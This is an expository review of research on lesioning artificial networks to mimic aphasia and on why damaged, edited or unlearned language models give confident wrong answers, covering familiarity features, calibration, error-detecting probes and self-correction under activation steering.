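No two stroke patients have quite the same lesion, but researchers can choose where to damage an artificial network and repeat that damage as often as they like. This should make it easier to test whether the type of an error identifies the location of the damage, but the results of the best-known early experiments were discouraging.

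### Networks that settle on a meaning

Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an Attractor Network*, trained a small network to turn 40 short written words into their meanings. They wanted to model deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, in which a person may read "apricot" aloud as "peach". The letters first produce a rough pattern over a set of meaning units. These units then exchange activity with "clean-up" units until the pattern stops changing.

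An attractor is a pattern the network settles into. Training gives each word its own attractor, and the starting patterns that lead to it make up its basin. Words with related meanings have similar attractors, so their basins tend to be next to each other.

A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how damage in either of two places can cause the same error. Suppose the attractor for "cat" is at 0 and the one for "dog" is at 10, with the boundary between their basins at 5. The letters of "cat" produce a starting value of 4, so the network settles at 0. If damage to the connections from the letters moves the starting value to 6, the network settles at 10 and outputs "dog". If damage to the clean-up units instead moves the boundary to 3, the starting value of 4 now falls in the basin for "dog", and the network again outputs "dog".

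Hinton and Shallice found much the same in the full network. They removed units or connections, or added noise to the weights, at various points between the letters and the clean-up units. Damage at nearly every location produced semantic errors, along with visual errors such as "cot" for "cat". Even damage close to the meaning units could cause visual errors, because words that look alike produce similar starting patterns, which the clean-up units have to separate. A semantic error was therefore poor evidence that the damage was in the part that represents meaning.

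Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, obtained similar mixtures of errors with other network designs and training methods. They also found that damage between letters and meaning impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to the clean-up connections did the reverse. The kind of word that failed was a better clue to the location of the damage than the type of error was. The network produced this crossed pattern without a separate store for either kind of word, although psychologists often treat such a pattern as evidence of separate modules.

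*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) points out that both studies used small networks built to model particular human disorders. A modern language model makes a single pass through its layers for each token, rather than settling into an attractor before it answers. But it still has to pick one token from the vocabulary, and related words often have the next-highest scores. Damage in many different places could therefore lower the right word's score and lead the model to produce the same related word instead.

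### Matching patients one at a time

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, a team at the University of South Carolina gave the Philadelphia Naming Test to LLaVA 1.6, which combines an image encoder with a 40-layer language model. In each run, the researchers damaged between 10% and 100% of the units in one layer of the language model and left the image encoder intact. They multiplied every weight attached to the chosen units by a random factor:

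w′ = w(1 + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

The noise was severe, with σ ranging from 1.1 to 2.0. At 1.1, about 18% of the affected weights change sign and their typical size grows by half. At 2.0, about 31% change sign and their typical size more than doubles. The researchers tested all 4,000 combinations of ten noise levels, ten proportions of units and 40 layers, running each with 50 random seeds.

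The damaged model called peas "corn", a pen a "pencil" and a tractor "sassd". Semantic, mixed and unrelated errors, nonwords and missing answers all reached the rates found in patients. Formal errors, which are real words that sound like the right one but are unrelated in meaning, reached only about 8% of responses at the most susceptible layer, compared with about 38% in the patients for whom they were the main error.

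The mix of errors varied with depth. With half the units damaged, damage to the first ten layers produced mainly missing answers, damage to layers 17 to 29 produced most of the semantic errors, and damage to the last dozen layers produced most of the nonwords. These are only tendencies; the semantic error "corn" for peas, for example, came from damage to layer 4. The same noise did far more harm in the early layers. Average accuracy was 20% after damage to the first layer and 72% after damage to the last, so some of the apparent effect of location may be due to the severity of the impairment.

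The researchers then looked for a run that resembled each of 278 patients. They compared seven counts, one for correct answers and six for types of error. A count matched if the difference was at most two standard deviations of the variation between two tests of the same patient. At least six of the seven counts matched for 97.8% of patients, and all seven matched for 79.5%.

Some of these matches were easy to achieve. For nonwords, the permitted difference was about 23 responses, but the average patient produced only 14, so a run with no nonwords would match an average patient on that count. The size of the search matters even more than this wide tolerance.

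| Model runs compared with each patient | Patients matched on at least six counts |
|---|---|
| One random run | 13.4% |
| Five random runs | 34.9% |
| Best of 4,000 settings with one seed | 90.9% |
| Best of 4,000 settings and 50 seeds | 97.8% |
| Median of the 50 seeds at the chosen setting | 55.8% |

If a single try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

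1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is one in a thousand and n is 4,000, the formula gives 98%. The real runs were not independent, so this is not the true chance rate, but it shows how a long search can find a match for almost any patient. The 55.8% figure is more cautious because it reflects how a setting typically performs, but the researchers had chosen that setting for its best result on the same patient.

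For a fairer comparison, with the same number of tries on each side, the researchers generated artificial profiles that kept the typical range of each count but, according to the main text, not the correlations between counts. Five artificial profiles matched 25.8% of patients, compared with 34.9% for five real runs. The damaged model's combinations of errors therefore seem somewhat more like those of patients than chance would produce. However, the supplement describes the artificial profiles as preserving the correlations, so it isn't clear what the nine-point advantage measures. The advantage disappeared when only five counts had to match (62.7% against 63.4%).

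The researchers tested whether the 97.8% differed significantly from the 13.4% for one random run. A more useful control would be the share of patients that artificial profiles match after an equally long search. Another would be to choose the setting using half of the pictures and test it on the other half, much as Dell and his colleagues used values from picture naming to predict word repetition.

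The matches also do little to locate the damage. Damaging 10% of layer 10 and damaging 30% of layer 34 both reproduced one patient's profile within the tolerance. Five other example patients also each matched at two different layers. The choice of units to damage within a layer made almost no difference, since targeting those most involved in naming matched 58.3% of patients and the standard method matched 59.4%. The researchers call the settings a compact description of a patient's errors and make no claim about where the patient's lesion is.

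### Whether the same pictures cause trouble

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (2026), a later study from the same group, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues compared the errors picture by picture, because a patient and a model can make the same number of semantic errors on entirely different pictures. They used the same model and grid of noise settings, along with repeated tests of 88 patients on 175 pictures. For each type of response, they ranked the pictures by how often each one drew that response, once for the patients and once for the model, and correlated the two rankings.

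They also measured how evenly the damaged model spread its probability over its ten most likely tokens:

flatness = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀)^(1/10) ÷ ((p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) / 10)

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities divided by their ordinary mean. It equals 1 when the probabilities are all equal and approaches 0 when one token dominates. For example, two candidates with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give about 0.2.

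| Response | Correlation between patients and model | Flatness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Semantic error | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Mixed error | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Unrelated word | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Formal error | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| No response | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Nonword that sounds like the target | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Other nonword | 0.08 | 0.83 |

The correlations for formal errors and for nonwords unlike the target were not statistically significant. The other six were, but they correspond to only about 10% to 25% shared variation in the rankings.

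The flatness figures fit the idea that a semantic error comes from mild competition and a nonword from a near-collapse. But by the formula in the supplement, each figure is an average over whole runs in which that response was the most common. It therefore also reflects the other answers in those runs, and doesn't show how flat the distribution was when the model said "corn".

The responses fell in the same order along this scale whether the researchers damaged early, middle or late layers. Damage to a given layer affected how far the distribution flattened, and the types of error followed from that. On this evidence, the type of error is a better guide to the severity of the damage than to its location, but it isn't a precise guide to severity. A statistical classifier that used flatness and five similar measures could identify correct answers, missing answers and nonwords unlike the target,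 but it never identified the five types in between, which include semantic errors.

For 117 of the 175 pictures, the most common error for both the patients and the model was giving no answer. When missing answers are left out, the patients and the model did not share a most common error on any picture. For a stethoscope, for instance, patients mostly produced nonwords, while the model mostly produced semantic errors.

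Yang and colleagues argue that these results support two separate stages of human word production. The model can choose between words but has no stage that assembles sounds. Errors in choosing a word should therefore occur on the same pictures in patients and in the model, while errors that depend on sound should not. The low correlation for formal errors fits this prediction.

Nonwords that resemble the target are a problem for the explanation based on stages. Dell's model places them in the second stage, yet their correlation of 0.35 is slightly higher than the 0.32 for semantic errors. Yang and colleagues had listed this category as uncertain in advance. They attribute the result to the same pictures being difficult for patients and the model, even though the two fail through different mechanisms. This is plausible, but general difficulty could explain the other correlations equally well,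 and then they wouldn't be evidence about stages.

The contrast between semantic and formal errors is also not sharp. The 95% intervals for their correlations overlap (0.17 to 0.46 for semantic errors and −0.04 to 0.26 for formal errors), and the correlation for formal errors rises to 0.27 when only layer 19 is damaged. The weak correlation for formal errors may come partly from mislabeled responses. When the earlier study applied stricter rules, only about 63% of the responses labeled as formal errors were real words that sounded like the target.

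A more serious difficulty is that the pattern depends on the software pipeline. Yang and colleagues ran four smaller models through a second pipeline and found significant correlations for only one or two response types in each. They also found few when they ran the original model through it. They reasonably conclude that the pipeline caused the difference, but the six matching types have therefore not yet been reproduced with a different pipeline, even in the same model.

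Even a stable pattern would show only that people use information about sound that this model lacks. It would not establish two stages, because people might use that information in a separate stage, in one that exchanges activity with word selection, or in a single process that handles words and sounds together. The effect of length is better evidence for a role of sound. Patients produced more nonwords for longer words, as one would expect if they had more sounds to assemble, but the model did not.

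### Damage to text-only models

*The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2025) adapts a clinical test to written text because most language models can't name pictures. The model answers open questions, such as what its first job was, chooses words that fit a description, answers yes-or-no questions and copies words and sentences. A scorer checks each open answer for 19 symptoms, including made-up words, missing function words and unclear meaning.

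Scoring these symptoms is difficult even for experts. Agreement between speech therapists, measured with Cohen's kappa, was 0.286, and agreement between their consensus and the automated scorer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was 0.255. Kappa is the share of possible agreement beyond chance that the raters actually reach:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if chance alone would produce 72% agreement, a kappa of 0.286 means that the raters agreed 80% of the time. Gemini is therefore about as consistent as the experts, but neither measures individual symptoms precisely.

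In their lesion study, Roll and colleagues used this battery on five models with about 1 billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. They set between 25% and 100% of the weights to zero in one matrix of one layer at a time. They tested seven matrices, four from attention and three from the feed-forward layer. The study produced 112,426 scored outputs.

At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. The mix of symptoms differed slightly more, with an overall distance of 3.7 percentage points between the two profiles, or 8.1 when the whole matrix was zeroed. Feed-forward damage led to more unclear meaning, stock phrases and drifting off topic, while attention damage led to more problems with sound and fluency. The difference remained when the researchers compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms,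 so it wasn't just a result of feed-forward damage being heavier. This is decent evidence that the mix of symptoms over many outputs depends on which component was damaged, but a difference of a few points is of little use for diagnosing a single answer.

Models trained to follow instructions had 81% fewer symptoms than their base versions, although the relative frequencies of the symptoms were similar (average correlation 0.857). Base models often give off-topic answers even without damage, which may account for part of the difference.

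Roll and colleagues used the same battery to score 6,000 samples of human speech, most of them from people with aphasia. The table shows the average frequency of the symptoms in each group.

| Symptoms | Human samples | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 17.6% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 18.5% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 13.9% | 1.4% |
| Sound | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Loops, stock phrases and off-topic answers | 15.1% | 32.3% |

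Difficulty finding words appeared in 22.2% of the human samples and 0.3% of the model outputs, while repetition loops appeared in 10.9% of the human samples and 43.4% of the outputs. Some of these loops occurred because the models always chose the most probable token. In a smaller test with one Gemma model, random sampling and a repetition penalty removed the loops that followed damage to one of the feed-forward matrices. It is harder to attribute the scarcity of word-finding and grammatical problems to the way the models generated text.

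In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) were more positive about how closely damaged models resemble patients. They looked for components linked to two types of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and leave out grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but with disrupted meaning. The researchers trained copies of two models, OLMo and OLMoE, on transcripts from each group and ranked the components by how much they contributed to the training. They then silenced or scrambled up to 2% of the components in the original models.

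OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its feed-forward layers consists of 64 smaller networks, the experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token. OLMo has ordinary feed-forward layers. In both models, damage to the selected components lowered the score on a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery more than random damage of the same size. In OLMoE, damage to the Wernicke components lowered the score faster than damage to the Broca components, while in OLMo the scores under the two kinds of damage converged.

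When asked "How are you today?", OLMoE with Broca damage answered only "Yes", and OLMo with Wernicke damage answered "You are not an AI model." These replies fit the labels, but the main score combines fluency, comprehension, repetition and naming into one number. A faster fall in that number shows more severe damage, but not a different type of aphasia. Random components are also a weak control, because any component that contributes strongly to learning a text may be important for language in general. Components ranked on transcripts from healthy speakers would be a better comparison.

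### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about whether damaged models resemble patients comes from whether a study searched for the closest matches. The picture-naming study looked for the run that best matched each patient, while Roll and colleagues mainly compared averages over all lesions. When they selected the lesions most similar to a type of aphasia, they too found some resemblance. But among the samples that experts scored, none of the 255 model outputs had a combination of symptoms that fitted a classic syndrome, compared with 50 of the 306 human samples.

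The tasks also allow different errors. A model that has to name a picture in one word has little chance to drift off topic or omit function words, so it can more easily resemble a patient doing the same task. The picture also has to pass from the image encoder through the language model's early layers, which may explain why damage to those layers so often left LLaVA without an answer.

The findings on depth disagree partly because the studies label errors differently. Roll and colleagues found that symptoms of meaning peaked in the first half of the layers, and symptoms of sound and fluency about 60% of the way through. In LLaVA, semantic errors came mostly from the middle and upper layers, and nonwords from the end. The Text Aphasia Battery counts made-up words as a problem of meaning, while the naming test counts them as nonwords, and Yang and colleagues assign them to sound. Symptoms of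 sound were also very rare in the text models, averaging a couple of hundred cases per symptom among the 112,426 outputs. Because the researchers rescaled each symptom to its own maximum, a peak in the graph can reflect few examples.

The type of damage may matter more than any of this. A layer adds its contribution to the running vector, so zeroing one of its matrices mostly removes or alters part of that contribution. The noise used on LLaVA enlarges the weights and reverses many of them, so the layer can add a large random vector. Shortly before the output, losing a small contribution may do little harm, but adding a large random vector can easily change the answer. This would explain why zeroing matrices beyond about 70% of the text models' depth had almost no effect, while adding noise to LLaVA's last layer still caused many errors.

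A comparison within LLaVA only partly supports this explanation. Among 81 patients, noise matched all seven counts for 36.5%, while two methods of silencing units did so for 26.5% and 6.7%. The researchers describe the two silencing methods as functionally equivalent, so the fourfold gap suggests that software details also affected these results.

The effect of damage also depends on model size. In a model with 7 billion parameters, Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms after zeroing a component in a single layer. The contrast between attention and feed-forward damage returned only when they damaged several layers at once. This agrees with Hochman and colleagues' finding that models of similar size have second paths for recalling facts, since another layer may be able to supply what the damaged one no longer does.

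### From lesions to edits

These results are hard to apply to edited models, first because adding noise doesn't replace a specific answer with a chosen one. A lesion therefore can't produce intrusions or reversions, the two errors that researchers have measured best in edited models. It is more like suppressing a fact, because the replacement has to come from other answers that still have high scores. Among errors after an edit, the closest counterpart is the third answer in Takahashi and colleagues' small models, which was neither the old object nor the new one.

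A ROME edit is also narrower than a lesion, because it changes one matrix's output mainly for keys that resemble the edited subject's key. Noise in a layer disturbs every question, so it may impair both the model's processing of the question and its recall of the answer. An error after a lesion could therefore combine several failures that a well-targeted edit would keep separate.

Picture naming is also a poor substitute for factual recall. Every item asks the same question, so the model can't confuse one relation with another. When LLaVA calls peas "corn", it may have misidentified the picture or chosen the wrong word for something it identified correctly. The test also counts both "dog" and "whiskers" for "cat" as semantic errors, although the first is closest to a same-type substitution and the second to a same-subject one. A task that asks for only one relation can't test Agarwal's finding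 that the relation takes effect before the subject.

Finally, a text model has no stage for assembling sounds, so it can't make an error like that of RGB, who wrote "clam" correctly but said "octopus". It does have to spell out names that consist of several tokens, and damage can interrupt this. About 8% of the damaged LLaVA's responses were nonwords that sounded somewhat like the target, and roughly a third of these kept at least half of its sounds. One damaged Gemma model, asked to choose the object used for cutting, answered "kneec" instead of "knife". The model probably began the right word and continued with the wrong token, though a clinician might classify this as an error of sound. Continuing with the wrong token would also explain how the edited model turned the surname Delon into Deloy.

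## Why wrong answers are stated with confidence, and whether models notice them

Whether a disturbed model names Lisbon as the capital of Spain or writes "I don't know" depends partly on its training. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with an obscure name in their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in Anthropic's online Transformer Circuits Thread. When they gave the model the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. When they asked it as an assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and declined to answer. Training on raw text rewards a plausible guess, and the model learns to decline during later training as an assistant.

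Many of the editing experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which never had the later training that chat models get. When GPT-J names the wrong city, the loss of the right one therefore explains most of the error. With a chat model, we also have to explain why it didn't decline to answer.

### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that show whether a model can recall facts about an entity. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers then passed the running vector at the last token of each name through a sparse autoencoder and scored every feature:

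s = f(known) − f(unknown)

where f is the share of entities in each group for which the feature is active. They ranked the features by their worst score across the four types of entity, so that a feature that worked only for films would rank low. The best ones were in the middle layers. One was active for LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while another was active for the invented names Wilson Brown and "Turquoise Submarine".

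The researchers next steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B along these directions. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse almost every question about unknown entities, and it also refused to give LeBron James's birthplace. Removing this direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-entity direction led the model to invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, but lowered the overall refusal rate only slightly. There is therefore stronger evidence that these directions can cause refusals than that they can cause invented answers. The added vectors were also about twice as long as the residual-stream vectors they were added to, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

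The same directions affect recall. The attention heads that carry attributes from the name to the final position attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known names, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. An unfamiliar name can weaken the extraction step that Geva and colleagues described, so a model that answers anyway is likely to guess something of the right type.

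Lindsey and colleagues traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates "known answer" features, which inhibit this group and let the model answer "Basketball". When the researchers turned on the known-answer features for Michael Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

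The reverse experiments gave less clear results. Inhibiting the known-answer features for Jordan only sometimes produced words of uncertainty such as "Hypothetical", and activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse. Most of the interesting effects required activations far above their normal level, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

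The researchers also examined an error that occurred without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-answer features were active, though less so than for Jordan. When they inhibited these features strongly, the model eventually refused. It had apparently recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed the refusal even though it didn't know the answer.

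### Losing the fact but not the recognition

An edit or steering vector might have the same effect by damaging a fact about Spain while the name "Spain" still registers as familiar. The refusal would remain off, and the model would output one of the capitals that still had high scores.

For an edit at the last token of the name, a simple calculation shows when this should happen. Let d be the direction along which later layers read familiarity, and Δ the vector that the edit adds:

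d·h′ = d·h + d·Δ

If Δ is nearly perpendicular to d, the last term is close to zero, and the edit can replace the capital without making the country seem unfamiliar. ROME's penalty on changing what follows "France is a" probably favours such a Δ, although it doesn't directly preserve familiarity. Steering only at the final position can't affect the familiarity signal at "Spain", because earlier tokens don't receive information from later ones, but it could still change the refusal.

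No one appears to have measured these directions in an edited model. The nearest test is of unlearning. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct forget 20 real people by gradient ascent, which trains a model to give the forgotten text a lower probability. Features for known entities became somewhat less active, but those for unknown entities did not become more active. The share of subject-related words in the vector at the person's name hardly changed.

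This fits the hypothesis, but the researchers measured it after pushing the forgetting as far as they could, and such training often damages other knowledge too. An intact recognition signal in a badly damaged model doesn't explain why a model that is still fluent names the wrong person. The researchers' method lowers the known-entity features and raises the unknown-entity ones. In a separate comparison on 100 people, it reduced correct answers from 81.1% to 46.8%, while the best rival method reduced them to 56.9%. If the hypothesis is right, the researchers' method should also produce more refusals, but the score counts only whether the right answer appears.

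Attention patterns in edited models give indirect evidence that editing makes a subject's name seem more familiar to the model. Wang and colleagues found that later heads attend more strongly to an edited subject, and *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) proposes that ROME and MEMIT draw excessive attention to the edited signal, which suppresses the old fact without erasing that fact. The known-entity direction also increases attention to the name, and the unknown-entity direction reduces it. But an unusually strong edit could attract attention without making the name seem more familiar.

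The abstentions that Cohen and colleagues counted after ROME edits are harder to explain with this hypothesis, unless the edits also made the subject seem unfamiliar. Measuring the familiarity features would help test this. If the hypothesis is right, they should be more active when the edited model names a wrong city than when it abstains.

Even a working recognition signal doesn't guarantee a refusal. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four unaltered Polish models with famous, obscure and invented names. The models' internal activity before the first word of an answer separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet their 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented ones, included only two refusals and one hedged reply. The models seem to contain information about whether a name is familiar without using it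 to refuse or hedge.

Recognition also appeared in models too small to answer reliably. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, separated the names about as well as the largest, with 11 billion. But under a strict judge, the smallest answered fully correctly about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest about 19. A more lenient judge raised these figures to 6 and 33, partly because the strict one penalised answers that had been cut short.

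Newer models also claim to recognise people who don't exist. According to *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 14% to 20% of invented names. A study of edited models would need to run the same check before editing, since some failures to refuse are not caused by the edit.

An "I don't know" can be misleading too. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had unlearned hazardous biology. In multiple-choice questions, models unlearned by gradient ascent often picked option E, "I don't know". They picked E about as often when the researchers replaced its text with "I like the weather in California". When the researchers randomized the option's position, models unlearned with one gradient ascent method chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the sentence about the weather 17.7%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

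On open questions, the model refused to answer 1.9% of the time before unlearning and 1.4% after RMU, a method that scrambles the internal representation of the forgotten material. Training the model afterwards to answer "I don't know" raised the refusal rate to 63.4%, but the model refused only 26.2% of questions both at first and when asked again. Gu and colleagues also tried moving the internal representation towards a refusal state, which produced a rate of 60.9% at first and 45.4% after the second question. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will treat the fact as unknown.

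### Calibration after an edit

A model is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as their probabilities suggest. Among answers with a probability of 0.8, for example, about 80% should be right. The usual measure sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

ECE stands for expected calibration error, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. A signed version, the miscalibration score (MCS), replaces the absolute gap with confidence minus accuracy, so it is positive when the model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident.

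Suppose an edited model gives 80 right answers with a confidence of 0.6 and 20 wrong ones with a confidence of 0.9. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50. The MCS is −0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.14, so the model counts as underconfident overall, even though it gives every wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9.

In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) applied these measures to ten models before and after editing with ROME, in-context editing and MEND, which trains a second network to compute the weight change. They counted the true object as correct before an edit and the inserted object as correct afterwards. Models edited with ROME or in-context editing were more accurate on the inserted facts than the unedited models were on the original facts. But on reworded questions, their calibration often stayed the same or got worse,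 and in most cases they became more underconfident. MEND, which often failed to make the edit, showed no stable pattern.

The researchers suggest that an edit succeeds as soon as the new object has the highest probability, so nothing raises that probability further to match the new accuracy. Models may also process inserted facts differently from learned ones. *KnowledgeDebugger* reports that after a ROME edit of Elon Musk's birthplace, the inserted answer, "Germany", was already the top token at layer 24, while in the unedited model a word associated with South Africa entered the top ten only at layer 39. However, an early lead doesn't determine the final probability.

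Edited models are underconfident on reworded questions, which is evidence against the idea that editing makes a model more certain of whatever it produces. It doesn't show that the models have low confidence in their wrong answers, as the example with 100 answers makes clear. Hasegawa and colleagues also tested only the edited facts, so they did not measure confidence when an edit to France made the model give a wrong capital for Spain, or when the model gave the Eiffel Tower's new location as its colour.

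Chat models were more overconfident than their base versions in most cases. Editing had the opposite effect and partly cancelled this overconfidence, so an edited chat model can look well calibrated because the two distortions offset each other.

Unlearning can increase a model's confidence. Gu and colleagues found that gradient ascent made the first token of an answer extremely predictable, often by giving very high scores to a few rare or irrelevant tokens. A model can therefore be highly confident when its output has broken down, as well as when it gives a plausible wrong answer.

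### Detecting an error without correcting it

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of error when the model didn't refuse to answer. In Gemma 2B, they found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on passages about undisclosed or unknown information. Its AUC was 0.73, which means it had a 73% chance of being more active before a randomly chosen wrong answer than before a randomly chosen right one, compared with 50% for guessing.

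A signal that detects wrong answers would be more useful if it could also correct them. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detection Without Correction*, using seven unedited models with up to 7 billion parameters. They had the models answer 500 trivia questions and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to separate right answers from wrong ones. They compared the probe with the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

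| Model | AUC of probe | AUC of output confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.671 | 0.752 |

In the five larger models, output confidence detected errors better than the probe did, but the probe can work before the model has written anything.

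The researchers then computed the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers and added it at the probe's best layer, just before the first answer token. They tried six strengths, three in each direction. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

This result may be so uniform because the steering changed very few answers. If it had changed many, a few should have become right by luck. A count of all changed answers, right or wrong, would show whether it did. The researchers acknowledge that steering at one position in one layer may also be too limited, or that the direction may accompany errors without causing them.

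Many of the wrong answers probably concerned facts that the models had never learned, and a direction for "correct answer" cannot supply a missing fact. An edited model may be different, because the old fact is still present if *One Mask to Rule Them All* is right. The paper describes neutralising an edit by removing part of the edited weights. This is a kind of correction, but it undoes the intervention and doesn't depend on the model detecting anything.

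Output confidence is also a limited way to detect wrong answers. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares prompts about real and invented inventors in Phi-2. The model's next-token probabilities were more spread out for the invented names (entropy of 3.4 to 6.3) than for the real ones (1.5 to 2.5), but the paper concludes that entropy alone can't separate confident recall from confident invention. With a generic prompt subtracted, the internal state for Tesla contained "alternating current", while the states for invented people contained only fragments of their names. An edited subject keeps most of its real associations, so it should look more like Tesla in this test, and the test might not reveal a wrong answer about it.

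### Self-correction under steering

A model can sometimes recover from steering on its own. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it with a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. The steering was still active, and the model's second attempt included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law from optics.

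The researchers set the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Claude 4.5 Haiku split each reply into attempts wherever it found an explicit restart, then scored each attempt. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of replies and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, none of the 7,892 replies contained a restart.

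The difference may have causes other than size. The researchers steered the 70-billion-parameter model about 41% of the way through its layers, and the smaller ones between 48% and 62%, so the largest model had a larger share of its layers left to respond to the steering. The count also leaves out cases where a model returned to the topic without saying so.

To find out what triggers a restart, the researchers copied the beginnings of steered replies into the same model without steering. The model corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of these corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. Reading the off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering made corrections less likely and less successful.

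The model's recovery after the restart is harder to explain. In 447 cases, the researchers scored how well the model stayed on topic while steering continued. The average score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after a relevant passage written without steering, and 54.5 in the model's own text after a correction. Relevant text accounts for about half of the recovery. The rest may be due to the wording of the correction, which may have provided especially helpful context, or to some internal mechanism the model used to resist the steering.

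Silencing 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while silencing random features did not lower it. Prompting the model to stop if it went off topic raised the rate to 14.8%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often but did not increase the share of restarts that helped.

### How people notice their errors

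According to a long-standing theory, people monitor their speech by listening to it as they would listen to someone else. In 2011, Nozari, Dell and Schwartz objected that some patients with aphasia understand speech well but miss their own errors, while others understand speech poorly but notice their own errors.

They proposed that the signal comes from conflict between candidate words during production. If "cat" has an activation of 0.6 in Dell's model and "dog" has 0.1, there is little conflict and an error is unlikely. If the activations are 0.35 and 0.33, noise can easily reverse their order, so the conflict is a sign that the chosen word may be wrong. The speaker can detect this conflict without hearing the word.

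On this account, patients with stronger connections between meaning and words should detect more of their semantic errors, and those with stronger connections between words and sounds should detect more of their sound errors. When the connections between meaning and words are weak, several words compete closely even on trials where the patient gives the right name, so high conflict no longer distinguishes errors from correct answers.

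The results from a group of patients agreed with this. Error detection was strongly related to the model's estimate of each patient's production skills, but not significantly related to comprehension. On this account, the patients most likely to say "dog" for "cat" because of weak connections are also among the least likely to notice the error. But the lack of a significant relation in one group doesn't rule out some role for comprehension.

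Conflict resembles a narrow margin between a model's top two answers. Roy and colleagues found that output confidence predicts errors, which fits this comparison. Results from the damaged LLaVA fit too, since its probabilities were more evenly spread in runs dominated by missing answers than in runs dominated by semantic errors. A strong rival answer, such as London in the prompts about Poland, should also create measurable conflict. But in these studies researchers calculate the confidence score, and nothing shows that the model itself uses a narrow margin to prevent an error.

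The comparison fails most clearly when the edit is strong. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ROME made the model almost certain to give the inserted answer to the edited question, which leaves hardly any conflict to detect.

McKenzie and colleagues' results are closer to the older theory, since reading the text was enough to trigger a correction. But a language model uses the same layers to read its earlier words and to choose the next one, so steering can impair both at once, whereas a patient with damaged speech production may still understand speech well. The steered model's error was also easier to detect. Any reader can see that a passage about body positions doesn't explain probability, but recognising that "Lisbon" is wrong requires knowing the capital of Spain.
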